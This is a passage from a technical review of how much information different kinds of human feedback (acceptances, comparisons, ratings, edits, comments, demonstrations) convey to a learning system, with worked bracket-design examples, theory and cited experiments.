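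Training a language model on the full data produced smaller gains. The version trained with the amounts people would pay gave the preferred response 51.6 percent of the time, compared with 51.1 percent for the version trained on comparisons alone. When responses were weighted by those amounts, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 percent. The version trained on comparisons did better on style. A simulation showed a much larger benefit, with 50 percent higher average reward, but the method received exact differences in worth, which no person could supply.

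Five dollars may reflect a mild preference for one person and a strong one for another. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation to put everyone on a common scale. This also erases real differences, because someone who cares intensely about every request ends up looking like someone who hardly cares about any. They partly avoid the problem by defining the goal as satisfying one developer's preference, not many people's. The amounts are also hypothetical, since nobody had to pay them, and surveys of what people would pay for public goods have shown that such statements can be very unreliable.

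The objection is weaker for a solver that works for one engineer, but the argument doesn't straightforwardly support ratings in that case. Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary rating scales because a 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as a 1. They collect something closer to a comparison with an amount attached. A restricted solver could also use that amount to learn what its client cares about most, and how much, which it couldn't learn from a bare choice between two designs.

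### Learning rewards from ratings

Ratings can be useful even if the distances between the scores mean nothing. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents R4, a method that learns a robot's reward function using only the order of a person's ratings of short stretches of its behaviour. At each step, R4 picks one example from every rating class, predicts each example's total reward and ranks the examples by that prediction. It then adjusts the reward function to reduce the squared difference between the predicted ranks and the person's ratings. If the person rated three examples 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the average squared difference is 2/3.

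Kharyal and colleagues prove that, with error-free ratings, the reward functions that minimise this difference are exactly those that order the examples as the ratings imply. An earlier method from 2024 pushed all examples with the same rating towards the same predicted reward, which could rule out the person's true reward function.

Sorting examples into ordered classes is an efficient way to collect comparisons. If a person divides 100 examples evenly among five classes, the ratings imply an order for 4,000 pairs. Those 4,000 comparisons are far from independent, because 100 five-point ratings carry at most 232 bits, but that limit is still more than twice the 100-bit limit for 100 direct comparisons.

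In six simulated robot tasks, R4 matched or beat the earlier rating method and three methods that learn from comparisons. In four of the tasks, it reached a higher final reward than any of them. Each method received the same number of answers, and a comparison requires looking at two examples while a rating requires only one. But the answers came from a program that had access to the true reward and scored every example without error, so the test left out the noise that made scores worse than comparisons in most of the experiments by Shah and colleagues.

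Kharyal and colleagues also tested R4 with eight people, who each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two robot tasks and chose how many classes to use. They used between 4 and 12, and some put only one example in a class. They often gave different ratings to behaviour that the program would have scored about the same. R4 still learned nearly as well from their ratings as from simulated ones, and better than the earlier rating method did. The participants rated the workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. None of them gave comparisons, so the study doesn't show whether R4's advantage over comparisons in simulation would hold with ratings from real people.

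## What one edit reveals

When people edit an output, they choose from every version they could have written, so an edit can contain at most the information needed to specify the new version. For 300 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 300 × log₂ 50,000, or about 4,700 bits. Real edits contain far less because people keep most of the original, and much of that information has little to do with what the person wants.

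In the bracket example, the solver can learn at most 4 bits about the engineer's ideal, and a single edit can provide all of them. Suppose the solver proposes design 8 and the engineer, whose ideal is design 14, changes it to design 14. Each of the sixteen ideals leads to a different edited design, so the edit identifies the ideal whichever design the solver proposes. If the engineer could only use or discard design 8, the solver would learn 0.70 bits. The edit does not show which other designs the engineer would have tolerated.

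People often stop before they reach their ideal, and the amount of information depends on where they stop:

| What the engineer does with design 8 | Information about the ideal |
|---|---|
| Moves it to the ideal | 4 bits |
| Moves it to the nearest acceptable design | 3.7 bits |
| Moves it one step towards the ideal, unless it is already acceptable | 1.5 bits |

These figures assume that the solver correctly accounts for the engineer's editing habit. If it treated every edited design as the ideal, it would place the ideal of the engineer who moves one step at position 9 instead of 14.

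### Counting the bits in a text edit

Let x be the request and its context, y the system's text and y′ the person's edited version. A language model q that has read x and y can give a probability for every possible y′, and the surprise of the edit is

−log₂ q(y′ | x, y)

The model predicts y′ one token at a time, so the total is the sum of the surprise of each token. Passages that the person left alone add almost nothing. *Learning to Model Editing Processes* (2022) uses a similar score, which combines the surprise of the editing operations (keep, insert, replace or delete) with that of the new words. The average surprise equals the entropy of the edit if q matches how people edit and is higher otherwise, so this method tends to overestimate the entropy.

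Even an exact figure for the entropy would overstate what the edit reveals about θ, the hidden preference, because

H(Y′ | x, y) = I(θ; Y′ | x, y) + H(Y′ | x, y, θ)

The last term is what would still be unpredictable to someone who knew exactly what the person wanted. Suppose the client is equally likely to want steel or aluminium, and the draft specifies steel. A client who wants steel leaves the draft alone, while one who wants aluminium rewrites the sentence in one of eight equally likely ways. Each rewrite has a probability of 1/16 and therefore a surprise of 4 bits, of which only 1 concerns the material and the other 3 come from the choice of phrasing.

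Rare strings can distort the count much more. If the engineer pastes in a part number made of twelve random letters and digits, the surprise rises by about 62 bits, but the solver learns nothing about how the engineer trades cost against weight. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposed a related measure, which estimates a person's share of a text by how much of its surprise the person's input explains. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) showed in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* that this measure has the same problem. They added eight meaningless identifiers to news articles and scored each padded article twice. With one language model as the evaluator, the average score was 0.17 when the evaluator's copy of the prompt lacked the identifiers and 0.68 when it included them, although the articles were identical. A random identifier has several times as much surprise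 per token as fluent prose, so a few of them can dominate the total.

The bits in the phrasing may be useless for designing a bracket but still carry information about the person. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. Some changes were as small as "cozy" to "comfortable" or "assistance" to "help". The edits moved the drafts closer to the writer's own unassisted style than to other people's. A solver that received many text edits could therefore learn to recognise how its client writes. It could not learn this from the engineer's edits if they could only change a position on the line.

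### Edits that supply missing facts

People also edit because they have information the system lacks. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 AI-drafted medical notes that clinicians had edited. They call an edit ungrounded if nothing in the model's input supports it, as when a doctor adds a recent lab result. Their automatic tagger found such edits in 57 percent of the notes. One of the researchers reviewed a sample of 20 and judged 80 percent to be genuine, which lowers the estimate to about 46 percent. Some ungrounded edits express the doctor's judgement or preference, but others, such as added lab results, supply information about the patient.

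To isolate information about the person, the model that scores the edit has to know the facts F as well as the original. Devatine and Abraham (2024) made a comparable adjustment in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*. They measured an edit by how much extra data a compression program needs to encode the new text after processing the old one. Four accounting experts each edited 200 AI answers with the correct information in front of them. The measure correlated with editing time at 0.71, and at 0.81 when the program also had the correct information. Text that the experts could copy from the reference then added little to the measure, which presumably matched the little work it took them.

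Jeong and colleagues also tested training on edits without this adjustment. Real edited notes are not public, so they used a language model to simulate edits to hospital summaries, drawing the content from summaries that clinicians had written. Training on the unfiltered edits made three small language models cover more of what clinicians consider important, but it also taught them to invent details. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing the ungrounded edits first kept much of the improvement in coverage with little or no loss of accuracy.

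They were less successful at separating personal preferences from general improvements. Their tagger's labels matched those of a panel of nurse practitioners on only 13 of 25 edits, and the practitioners were unanimous on only 16. A designer who wanted to remove the personal part of edits before passing them to a restricted solver would face the same difficulty.

### The simpler signals inside an edit

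By the data processing inequality, an edit reveals at least as much as any simpler signal derived from it, such as whether the person changed anything, which version they preferred, or how far apart the two versions are. If the engineer always moves design 8 to the ideal, the length of the move alone gives 3.1 of the edit's 4 bits, and the direction adds the other 0.9.

A person who uses an output without changing it has in effect accepted it. Software that saves only the original draft and the final version can't distinguish a draft that somebody approved from one that nobody opened. Simulated users need a separate step for deciding whether to accept a draft. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), GPT-4 plays the user and first decides whether a draft already meets the user's preferences. Without that step, it edited every draft, including the satisfactory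 ones.

The size of an edit is a rough substitute for a rating. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), 30 people rated AI summaries from 0 to 100 for a given audience and then revised them. Larger edits went with lower ratings, but the correlation was only −0.32. One reason may be that a person can fix a serious error by changing one word, or cut half of a text that was nearly good enough. People also differ in how much work they are willing to put into editing.

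### Three ways to learn from edits

Misra and colleagues analysed three training methods that each use a different part of the edit. Most of the analysis relies on two assumptions about the user. The first is that the chance of editing y into y′, divided by the chance of the reverse edit, equals the ratio of the two texts' probabilities under the best policy. (A policy is a rule for producing responses, and the best one here balances keeping expected editing low against staying close to the original model.) The second is that the user has at least a probability γ of turning any draft into the best response in a single edit.

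Imitation trains the model to produce y′ directly. The number of examples needed to reduce the sampling error to ε grows as 1/ε². More examples of the same kind do not remove a second error, of order up to (1 − γ)·D, where D is the average distance between the original model's responses and those of the best policy.

**Preference learning** uses direct preference optimization to train the model to favour y′ over y. The number of examples needed again grows as 1/ε², multiplied by a coefficient that depends on how well the edited pairs cover the differences between candidate models. This bound does not depend on γ, and no fixed error remains.

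**Learning from cost** trains a second model to predict the edit distance, then uses reinforcement learning to reduce it. The bound depends on how complicated the cost function may be, and on whether the original model produces the best policy's responses often enough.

One edit may fix only some of a draft's problems, and imitation copies whatever problems remain. Misra and colleagues prove that a round of editing closes at least a fraction γ of the distance to the best policy, so as much as nine tenths of the distance may remain when γ is 0.1, compared with a tenth when γ is 0.9. In the bracket example, an engineer whose ideal is 14 might change design 8 only to 9. Imitation would then teach the solver to propose 9, whereas preference learning would teach it only that 9 is better than 8, so 14 could still be better than 9.

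The experiments tested imitation and preference learning on two writing tasks, with 20,000 training examples for summaries and 10,000 for emails. A language model with 8 billion parameters wrote the drafts, and a larger one simulated the user. Each type of source document had hidden preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". A thorough user edited for all of them, while a partial user edited for a random selection. After training, the thorough user edited every model's drafts for 200 new requests. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better, and a value above 1 means the user changed more tokens than the draft contained.

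| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference learning | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit choice among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

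Training a model to imitate thorough edits nearly halved the editing its summaries needed, but imitating partial edits made almost no difference. That fits the theory, although the result for partial edits varied a good deal between runs. Preference learning did better than imitation in three of the four cases, but in the fourth, summaries with thorough edits, it did worse than no training. Models trained with preference learning, alone or in combination, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so Misra and colleagues had to trim the output.

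The bandit in the last row used UCB to choose among the trained models during the 200 requests, with the size of each edit as the loss. It fell short of the best method by at most 0.159 in any column, about the same as training on both objectives together (0.161) and much less than imitation (0.577) or preference learning (0.870). The results were similar when a different language model simulated the user at test time. Misra and colleagues did not test learning from cost, because it was hard to implement.

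Real people may edit less thoroughly than the simulated users. When Gröner and Chiou gave people and GPT-4o similar summaries to revise for children, the people's versions averaged 88 tokens and GPT-4o's averaged 157. Baumler and colleagues found that edited drafts were still closer in style to AI text than to the participants' own writing, yet participants considered them just as representative of their style as what they wrote alone. A model that imitated these edits would keep much of the original AI style, and the participants might not mind.

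### Coactive learning

A learning system can do well without ever seeing the best answer. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) study a system that shows the user an output and receives a somewhat better one in return. A user gives this kind of feedback by nudging a robot's arm in the right direction, or by renting film B after the system recommended film A, even if a better film C was available.

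Let U be the worth of an output to the user and y* the best output for the request. Feedback is α-informative if

U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α · (U(y*) − U(y)) − ξ

where α lies between 0 and 1, and ξ allows for occasions when the user improves the output too little or makes it worse. With α = 0.1 and ξ = 0, every response closes at least a tenth of the gap to the best output.

Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, describes each output by a list of features φ(x, y) and keeps a weight for each feature in a list w. Each round has three steps:

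1. Show the output with the highest weighted sum, w·φ(x, y).
2. Receive the improved version ȳ.
3. Add φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y) to w.

If the true worth is also a weighted sum, with weights w*, and no feature list is longer than R (as a vector), then the average regret after T rounds is at most

2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (average of ξ) / α

The proof compares the length of w with its dot product with w*. The algorithm showed y because y had the highest score, so the step towards ȳ never has a positive dot product with the current weights, and the length of w grows no faster than 2R√T. This limits w·w* to at most 2R‖w*‖√T. But w·w* also equals the sum of all the improvements the user has made, so the average improvement must shrink as T grows. Since each improvement is at least a fraction α of the remaining gap (apart from ξ), the average gap must shrink too.

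The bound for α = 0.1 is ten times the bound for α = 1, but in a simulation with search results, the penalty for weak feedback was much smaller, probably because many responses improved the ranking by more than the required minimum. Shivaswamy and Joachims also checked whether ordinary behaviour provides usable improvements. They took search results shown to 16 students and moved to the top the ones each student had clicked. The new ranking was better, according to independent assessors' judgements, for about 60 percent of queries and worse for about 10 percent. For most of the remaining queries, the clicks left the ranking unchanged.

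In a duel, the learner chooses the second option and sometimes shows one that may be poor in order to test it. In coactive learning, the user supplies the second option, and the preference perceptron always shows its best guess. A designer can limit what a restricted solver learns from acceptances or comparisons by preventing it from choosing informative questions. Edits remove this safeguard, because an engineer who edits volunteers information in response to whatever the solver proposes.

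Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. Their hard case introduces a new feature in every round, so nothing learned earlier helps, and the rate holds even though the user always returns the best answer. Learning can be much faster when the number of features is fixed and the user always chooses the best available option. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) gives an algorithm with total regret of order log T. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) cites an earlier bound of exp(O(d log d)) for d features, which does not grow with T but is enormous even for ten features. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) achieves constant regret and a finite number of mistakes when the options are solutions to problems with whole-number constraints.

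*Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) covers users who, like most people, don't always choose the best option. If D is the total value the user loses through poor choices, the learner's regret relative to the user's actual choices depends on √D, so occasional mistakes add only limited regret.

### Corrections and comments in words

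An edit shows what the person changed but leaves the learner to guess why. A comment such as "too heavy, and the bolt holes are on the wrong side" can give the reason. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study a learner that receives only comments and never sees the score by which it is judged. They make three assumptions:

- The learner has a set of hypotheses that includes the truth, and it can work out what score each hypothesis would give to any output.
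- It can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with a comment.
- The comments are unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits them better than the true one.

They measure difficulty by the *transfer eluder dimension*. This is the length of the longest sequence of outputs in which, for each new output, two hypotheses that agree with the comments on all the earlier outputs still predict clearly different scores. If the comments are random text, the sequence never ends.

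Their main example is a hidden solution with L steps and S possible choices at each step. The score is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. An engineer's ten separate requirements for a bracket, each with four options, have the same structure. All 4¹⁰ combinations are equally likely at first, so the hidden preference has 20 bits of entropy. The table's last column gives the average information in the response to the solver's first proposal.

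| Feedback | Order of difficulty | With L = 10, S = 4 | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole design is right | S^L | 1,048,576 | 0.00002 bits |
| Which choice is the first wrong one | S · L | 40 | 1.1 bits |
| A correction of the first wrong choice | L | 10 | 2.7 bits |
| The complete right design | 1 | 1 | 20 bits |

A partial edit can work like the correction in the third row, and a complete edit like the fourth row. Even pointing to the first mistake is exponentially better than giving an overall verdict, because the learner can settle one choice before moving to the next.

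That advantage depends on an all-or-nothing score. If the engineer instead reported how many of the ten choices were right, the solver could change one choice at a time, see how the count changed, and identify the whole design within 21 proposals. Language feedback is therefore exponentially faster than a score when what the user wants has many separate parts, the score shows only whether all of them are satisfied, and the comment identifies which part is wrong. A comment like "not quite right" would be no more useful than a discard.

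Xu and colleagues also prove more generally that if comments distinguish any two hypotheses at least as well as their scores would, then learning from comments is no harder than learning from scores, as measured by the transfer eluder dimension. Some useful comments do not meet this condition. For example, a person might state the best answer without revealing how good any other answer is. This dimension is then infinite, even though the learner can simply use the answer it was given. It therefore does not give a lower bound on difficulty, and finding one remains an open problem.

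The HELiX algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the comments so far. If one output is best under all of them, HELiX proposes it. Otherwise, it proposes the output that looks best under the most optimistic hypothesis. Its regret over T rounds grows at most as T^(3/4), or as √T if the check on hypotheses has a more convenient form. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, a version in which a language model generates and scores the hypotheses did better than the same model reasoning its way to a single action.

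Real comments can be vague, and a learner may misread them. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) treats each requirement a learner extracts from a comment as a guess to test before relying on it. In a simulated film recommendation task, this method found a suitable film within 20 attempts in 73 percent of cases, compared with at most 42 percent for methods that only prompted a language model with the feedback.

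## Experiments that set the kinds of feedback side by side

In a few experiments, one learner receives several kinds of feedback about the same hidden preference, usually from a program that simulates a person. Many of these experiments include *demonstrations*, in which the person shows the desired behaviour from scratch. A demonstration is like an edit without an original, because the person chooses among everything they could have produced.

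### Demonstrations and comparisons

Jeon and colleagues built eight grids of 25 by 25 coloured cells, each with ten pairs of start and goal points. The reward for a route depended on the colours it crossed and on three hidden weights. The learner asked ten questions in four of the grids and was tested on the other four. For each question, it could request the best route between two points or ask which of two routes was better. The simulated person never made a mistake, so the learner could discard every set of weights that conflicted with an answer.

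On average over 50 sets of true weights, demonstrations eliminated many candidates at first but soon stopped helping. Comparisons took longer but eliminated more in the end. A learner that could use both had lower regret than one limited to demonstrations, and it reached that level with fewer questions than one limited to comparisons.

Demonstrations stop helping because two sets of weights can lead to the same best route, and demonstrating that route can't distinguish them, though comparing two inferior routes sometimes can. Comparisons are slow because ten of them provide at most 10 bits of information. The rule for choosing questions also somewhat favoured demonstrations, since it judged a demonstration by the average number of candidates it would leave and a comparison by the largest number it could leave.

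*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that, under the Boltzmann rule, a robot that will receive both demonstrations and comparisons gets at least as much information by collecting the demonstrations first as by collecting them last. This is because the robot can use the demonstrations to choose its comparisons, but it doesn't choose what the person demonstrates. The theorem doesn't establish whether a demonstration is worth requesting at all.

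Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) report in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that the most informative kind of feedback depends on how reliable the person is. They used smaller grids with four colours and calculated the expected information from the best question of each kind. Demonstrations were the most informative when β, the reliability in the Boltzmann rule, was high, but comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low, even though it was the same for both. In a separate toy example, the order reversed near β = 1, but that number depends on the scale of the rewards.

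An unreliable person who can choose anything will often choose something that reveals little. A comparison can leave out those options and offer two whose difference matters. The same reversal occurs in the bracket example. Suppose the engineer can change a proposal to any of the sixteen designs and chooses by the Boltzmann rule, losing one unit of reward for each step from the ideal. At β = 2, the edit reveals 2.9 bits about the ideal, while a comparison of designs 1 and 16 reveals 0.93. At β = 0.1, the edit reveals 0.08 bits and the comparison 0.13.

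A learner that assumes the wrong β will therefore misinterpret answers and may also ask for the wrong kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Estimating β from a person's other answers, instead of assuming β = 1, improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons. It helped especially when the learner could choose between the two. In simulations, overestimating β harmed the final result much more than underestimating it, because the learner then treated mistakes as strong evidence.

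More feedback can make a learner worse if its model of how people respond omits something that affects their responses. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), 500 simulated people each gave one demonstration and then ten comparisons. One method had information about only two of the three features that mattered. It attributed the answers to those two, so its performance fell as comparisons accumulated.

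### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz and colleagues ran a broader test in 2025 that covered ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and two kinds of description. The descriptions scored a typical situation or compared two of them, instead of judging a particular stretch of behaviour. The ten tasks included simulated walking, swimming and driving. For each kind of feedback, the researchers trained a reward model on about 10,000 answers and then trained an agent to maximise the predicted reward.

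Descriptions generally gave the best results, although demonstrations did better in the swimming task. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons in many of the tasks. When the researchers reduced the number of answers, comparisons held up relatively well but ratings got noticeably worse. That test may have been unfair to ratings, because the researchers kept the boundaries between scores from the full data set instead of recalculating them for the smaller samples.

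The simulation also calculated ratings and comparisons directly from the true reward, but took corrections and demonstrations from previously trained agents, which were good but not optimal. It included a correction only if it earned more reward than the original behaviour. Real people might find it easier to rate a movement than to correct it, or might correct it badly, but the experiment tested neither possibility. It also used roughly the same number of answers for each kind of feedback, regardless of how much effort they would have taken a person.

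Combining all six reward models did not reliably help. The combination matched the best single kind of feedback in one running task but did no better than the average in a walking task. In preliminary trials, every pair that excluded corrections beat both of its components, so adding a weak source of feedback can cancel the benefit of a strong one.

### Choosing questions by information and cost

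*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that lets a robot choose whether to ask a person for a demonstration, a correction, a comparison or a yes-or-no verdict. The algorithm calculates the expected information from the best question of each kind, and can divide this by the logarithm of the effort assigned to the question. The researchers set the effort at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a verdict, as illustrative values rather than measurements.

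Dividing by the logarithm of the cost, rather than the cost itself, makes INQUIRE more likely to choose high-cost questions. Suppose a demonstration would reveal 1 bit at a cost of 20, and a verdict 0.5 bits at a cost of 5. The verdict would reveal twice as much per unit of cost, but INQUIRE would choose the demonstration because the logarithm of 20 is only 1.9 times that of 5. The choice can also depend on the unit of cost, such as whether a designer enters seconds or minutes.

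Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE in four simulated domains, with twenty questions per run and a teacher that made no mistakes. When all questions cost the same, the algorithm usually requested one demonstration, then comparisons. In a domain without demonstrations, it requested corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions, then comparisons. When the assigned costs applied, it generally requested more verdicts. On average, it learned better than algorithms limited to one kind of feedback and better than one that always began with three demonstrations. Its advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same situation, so a second demonstration would mostly repeat the first.

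Verdicts on single movements are the closest match here to acceptance signals, but the test probably understates what they can reveal. The simulated teacher approved any movement in the top quarter of a random sample (Callaghan, 2023, *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*). INQUIRE's response model, however, treated each approval as if the teacher had chosen that movement over all the sampled alternatives, which would be much stronger praise. An algorithm with the right threshold might have learned more from the same verdicts.

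### Good-or-bad labels and pairs in language models

For language models, the main question has been whether training needs pairs of responses. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that uses only labels marking single responses as good or bad. It is named after two psychologists who found that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

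Let r be the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become under the new model than under the original one. KTO adjusts the model to increase

λ_D · logistic(b(r − z₀)) for a good response

λ_U · logistic(b(z₀ − r)) for a bad response

where b sets how quickly the value levels off, and the two λ's set the weight of good and bad examples. The reference point z₀ measures how far the new model has moved from the original on average. Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares the winner's r with the loser's r instead. KTO thus replaces the second response with a general standard, as an acceptance signal does.

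Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO by splitting each pair into one good and one bad example, so n comparisons became 2n labels. KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. It could also match DPO with up to 90 percent fewer good examples.

This is stronger evidence about training methods than about information. The 2n labels came from the n comparisons, so by the data processing inequality they cannot contain more information than the comparisons did. A label of "good" meant only that the person preferred the response to another one, and they might have discarded both. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO's success doesn't depend on taking its labels from pairs, but that doesn't show how many bits a real decision to use or discard a response would carry.

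A simpler baseline, which gave the model a reward of +1 for a good response and −1 for a bad one, performed as well as DPO on six of seven models but fell well behind on the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, however, both methods added almost nothing to ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, so a tie at that size is weak evidence that the kinds of feedback they use are equally useful.

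*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO to diffusion language models, and *SLIME* (2026) repeats the finding that KTO can match paired methods. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) considers how a developer should divide a budget between comparisons and pseudo-labels (approximate labels that stand in for true ones) if their costs differ. It describes its theoretical model of that choice as the first.

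Even among methods that use only comparisons, the best one can depend on how many comparisons are collected. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) simulated the ranking of 100 items with 500 to 20,000 comparisons. Swiss InfoGain did best over most of that range, but Borda-Copeland clearly overtook it above about 15,000. With 100 items there are 4,950 possible pairs, so 15,000 comparisons is about three per pair, far more than most people would give.

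### Why the ranking depends on the measure

The ranking of different kinds of feedback can depend on whether an experiment measures bits of information per answer, bits per minute of the person's time, or how much the feedback improves a decision.

The order can easily reverse when feedback is measured in bits per minute. Suppose an engineer spends 20 seconds deciding whether to use design 8, or five minutes changing it to their ideal. The edit reveals 4 bits, or 0.8 per minute. The decision reveals only 0.70 bits, but that is 2.1 per minute. But if the engineer needed the edit for their own work, collecting it as feedback takes no extra time, just like collecting an acceptance signal.

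For decisions, the standard measure in preference elicitation is the *expected value of information*. Let d be a decision, such as which bracket to make, and U(d, θ) its worth to a person with hidden preference θ. The expected value of seeing feedback Y is

EVOI(Y) = E[max over d of E(U(d, θ) | Y)] − max over d of E(U(d, θ))

The first term is the average value of the best decision the learner could make after seeing the feedback, and the second is the value of the best decision it could make without the feedback. If the learner would make the same decision whatever the feedback was, the difference is zero.

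A full bit of information can be worthless by this measure. Suppose the workshop can make only designs 15 and 16, and a design loses one unit of worth for each step it is from the engineer's ideal. If all sixteen ideals are equally likely, the solver should choose 15, which is the better design unless the ideal is 16. Asking the engineer to compare designs 8 and 9 yields exactly 1 bit about the ideal, but 15 remains the best choice after either answer. Asking them to compare 15 and 16 yields only 0.34 bits, but improves the decision by one step in one case out of sixteen. For a restricted solver, the comparison of 8 and 9 would be a pure loss, because it reveals something about the engineer without improving the decision.

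The value also depends on what counts as a good decision. In the next table, the workshop can make all sixteen designs, and the solver must choose a final one after a single response. Without feedback, its best choice is on average four steps from the ideal and has a 19 percent chance of being usable (within one step of the ideal). All figures are calculated for an engineer who makes no mistakes.

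| Response | Bits about the ideal | Reduction in average distance | Chance that the final design is usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use or discard design 8 | 0.70 | 0.13 steps | 38% |
| Compare designs 8 and 9 | 1 | 2 steps | 38% |
| Rate design 8 on five points | 1.58 | 0.38 steps | 56% |
| Rate design 1 on five points | 2.31 | 3.25 steps | 94% |
| Change design 8 to the ideal | 4 | 4 steps | 100% |

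The rating of design 8 reveals more bits than the comparison but reduces the average distance much less, because no single design is close to all the ideals that fit a middling score. The comparison shows which half of the line to choose from. But if the engineer cares only whether the final design is usable, the rating is better than the comparison, and the comparison is no better than the acceptance signal.

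The experiments show similar disagreements. When Ghosal and colleagues' learner underestimated β, its estimates of the reward weights were less accurate, but the routes it chose were about as good as before. Metz and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how closely a learned reward matched the true one and how well the resulting agent performed. In one task, agents came close to expert performance even though their learned rewards correlated poorly with the true reward. Final performance, like regret, is a poor guide to how much the learner found out about the person.

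### The four kinds of feedback compared

None of these experiments collected all four kinds of feedback from the same people and measured the bits in each. The table below combines results from different settings, so its rows aren't a direct ranking. M marks a figure measured or estimated from people's responses, C a calculation, and A an assumption. The ceiling for an edit includes all the information in the new text, not only the information about the hidden preference.

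| Kind of feedback | Ceiling | Effect of noise | Person's time | What it cannot show by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance signal | 1 bit on average (C) | With 10 percent errors, the response to design 8 falls from 0.70 to 0.34 bits (C) | Nothing beyond the decision itself (A) | Why the person used or discarded the output, or what the alternative was |
| Comparison | 1 bit on average (C) | People made 6 to 40 percent errors on factual tasks (M); random errors at those rates would leave at most 0.67 to 0.03 bits (C) | 44 to 73 percent as long as scoring, for whole tasks (M) | Whether either output is good enough to use |
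| Rating | 3.3 bits on a ten-point scale (C) | At least 0.81 bits remain on a ten-point scale, if people don't simply repeat remembered answers (M) | About 4.3 seconds on a ten-point scale (M) | What a better output would look like, or whether the person's standards have shifted |
| Edit | About 4,700 bits for 300 words (C) | With β = 2, an edit to any of sixteen designs reveals 2.9 of 4 bits (C) | Longer for larger edits, with a correlation of 0.71 between size and time (M) | Which other versions the person would have accepted |

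## How single acceptances add up over many interactions

A client who uses a solver every day may accept or discard thousands of outputs in a year. Each decision carries at most 1 bit on average, so the total the solver learns depends on how much new information each decision adds to the earlier ones.

### The chain rule

Let Y₁ to Yₙ be one client's responses to n proposals. The chain rule for mutual information splits the total into steps:

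I(θ; Y₁, …, Yₙ) = I(θ; Y₁) + I(θ; Y₂ | Y₁) + … + I(θ; Yₙ | Y₁, …, Yₙ₋₁)

Each term on the right is the information that one response adds for a solver that remembers all the earlier ones. No term can exceed 1 bit, so n acceptance signals carry at most n bits. This holds even if the solver uses earlier responses to pick each proposal, because those responses are the only way the client affects the pick. The total also cannot exceed H(θ), the entropy of the solver's initial beliefs about θ. An engineer whose only hidden preference is a position on the line of sixteen designs can reveal at most 4 bits, however many proposals they respond to.

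A response that overlaps with earlier ones adds less information than it would alone. Under the strict rule, the response to design 8 yields 0.70 bits, and proposing design 8 again adds nothing. Proposing design 9 next adds 0.49 bits, because most engineers who would use design 9 would also use design 8. Even proposing design 11 instead adds only 0.63 bits, because any engineer who accepts design 8 would reject design 11.

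Asking about the same design again reveals more when people make mistakes. If 10 percent of responses are flipped by mistake, the first response to design 8 yields 0.34 bits and a second adds 0.16. Further repeats bring the total closer to 0.70 bits but never above it, because they only correct errors in the answer to one question.

Responses can also make each other more informative, so that together they reveal more than the sum of what each would reveal alone. Scarlett and Cevher (2019) show in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* that this cannot happen if the responses are independent of one another once the hidden quantity is fixed. When the hidden quantity is the engineer's ideal and the solver is also unsure of the engineer's tolerance, the responses do not meet this condition, because the tolerance affects all of them. Once early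 responses have shown how tolerant the engineer is, later ones can reveal more about the ideal than they would have at the start.

*Entropic Regret I*, an essay on learning theory, uses the chain rule to bound a learner's losses. It covers environments without randomness, where a learner that risks a loss in a round can also expect to gain information in that round. The total information cannot exceed the entropy of the learner's starting beliefs, so the total expected loss is bounded too.

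### Passive records and adaptive questioning

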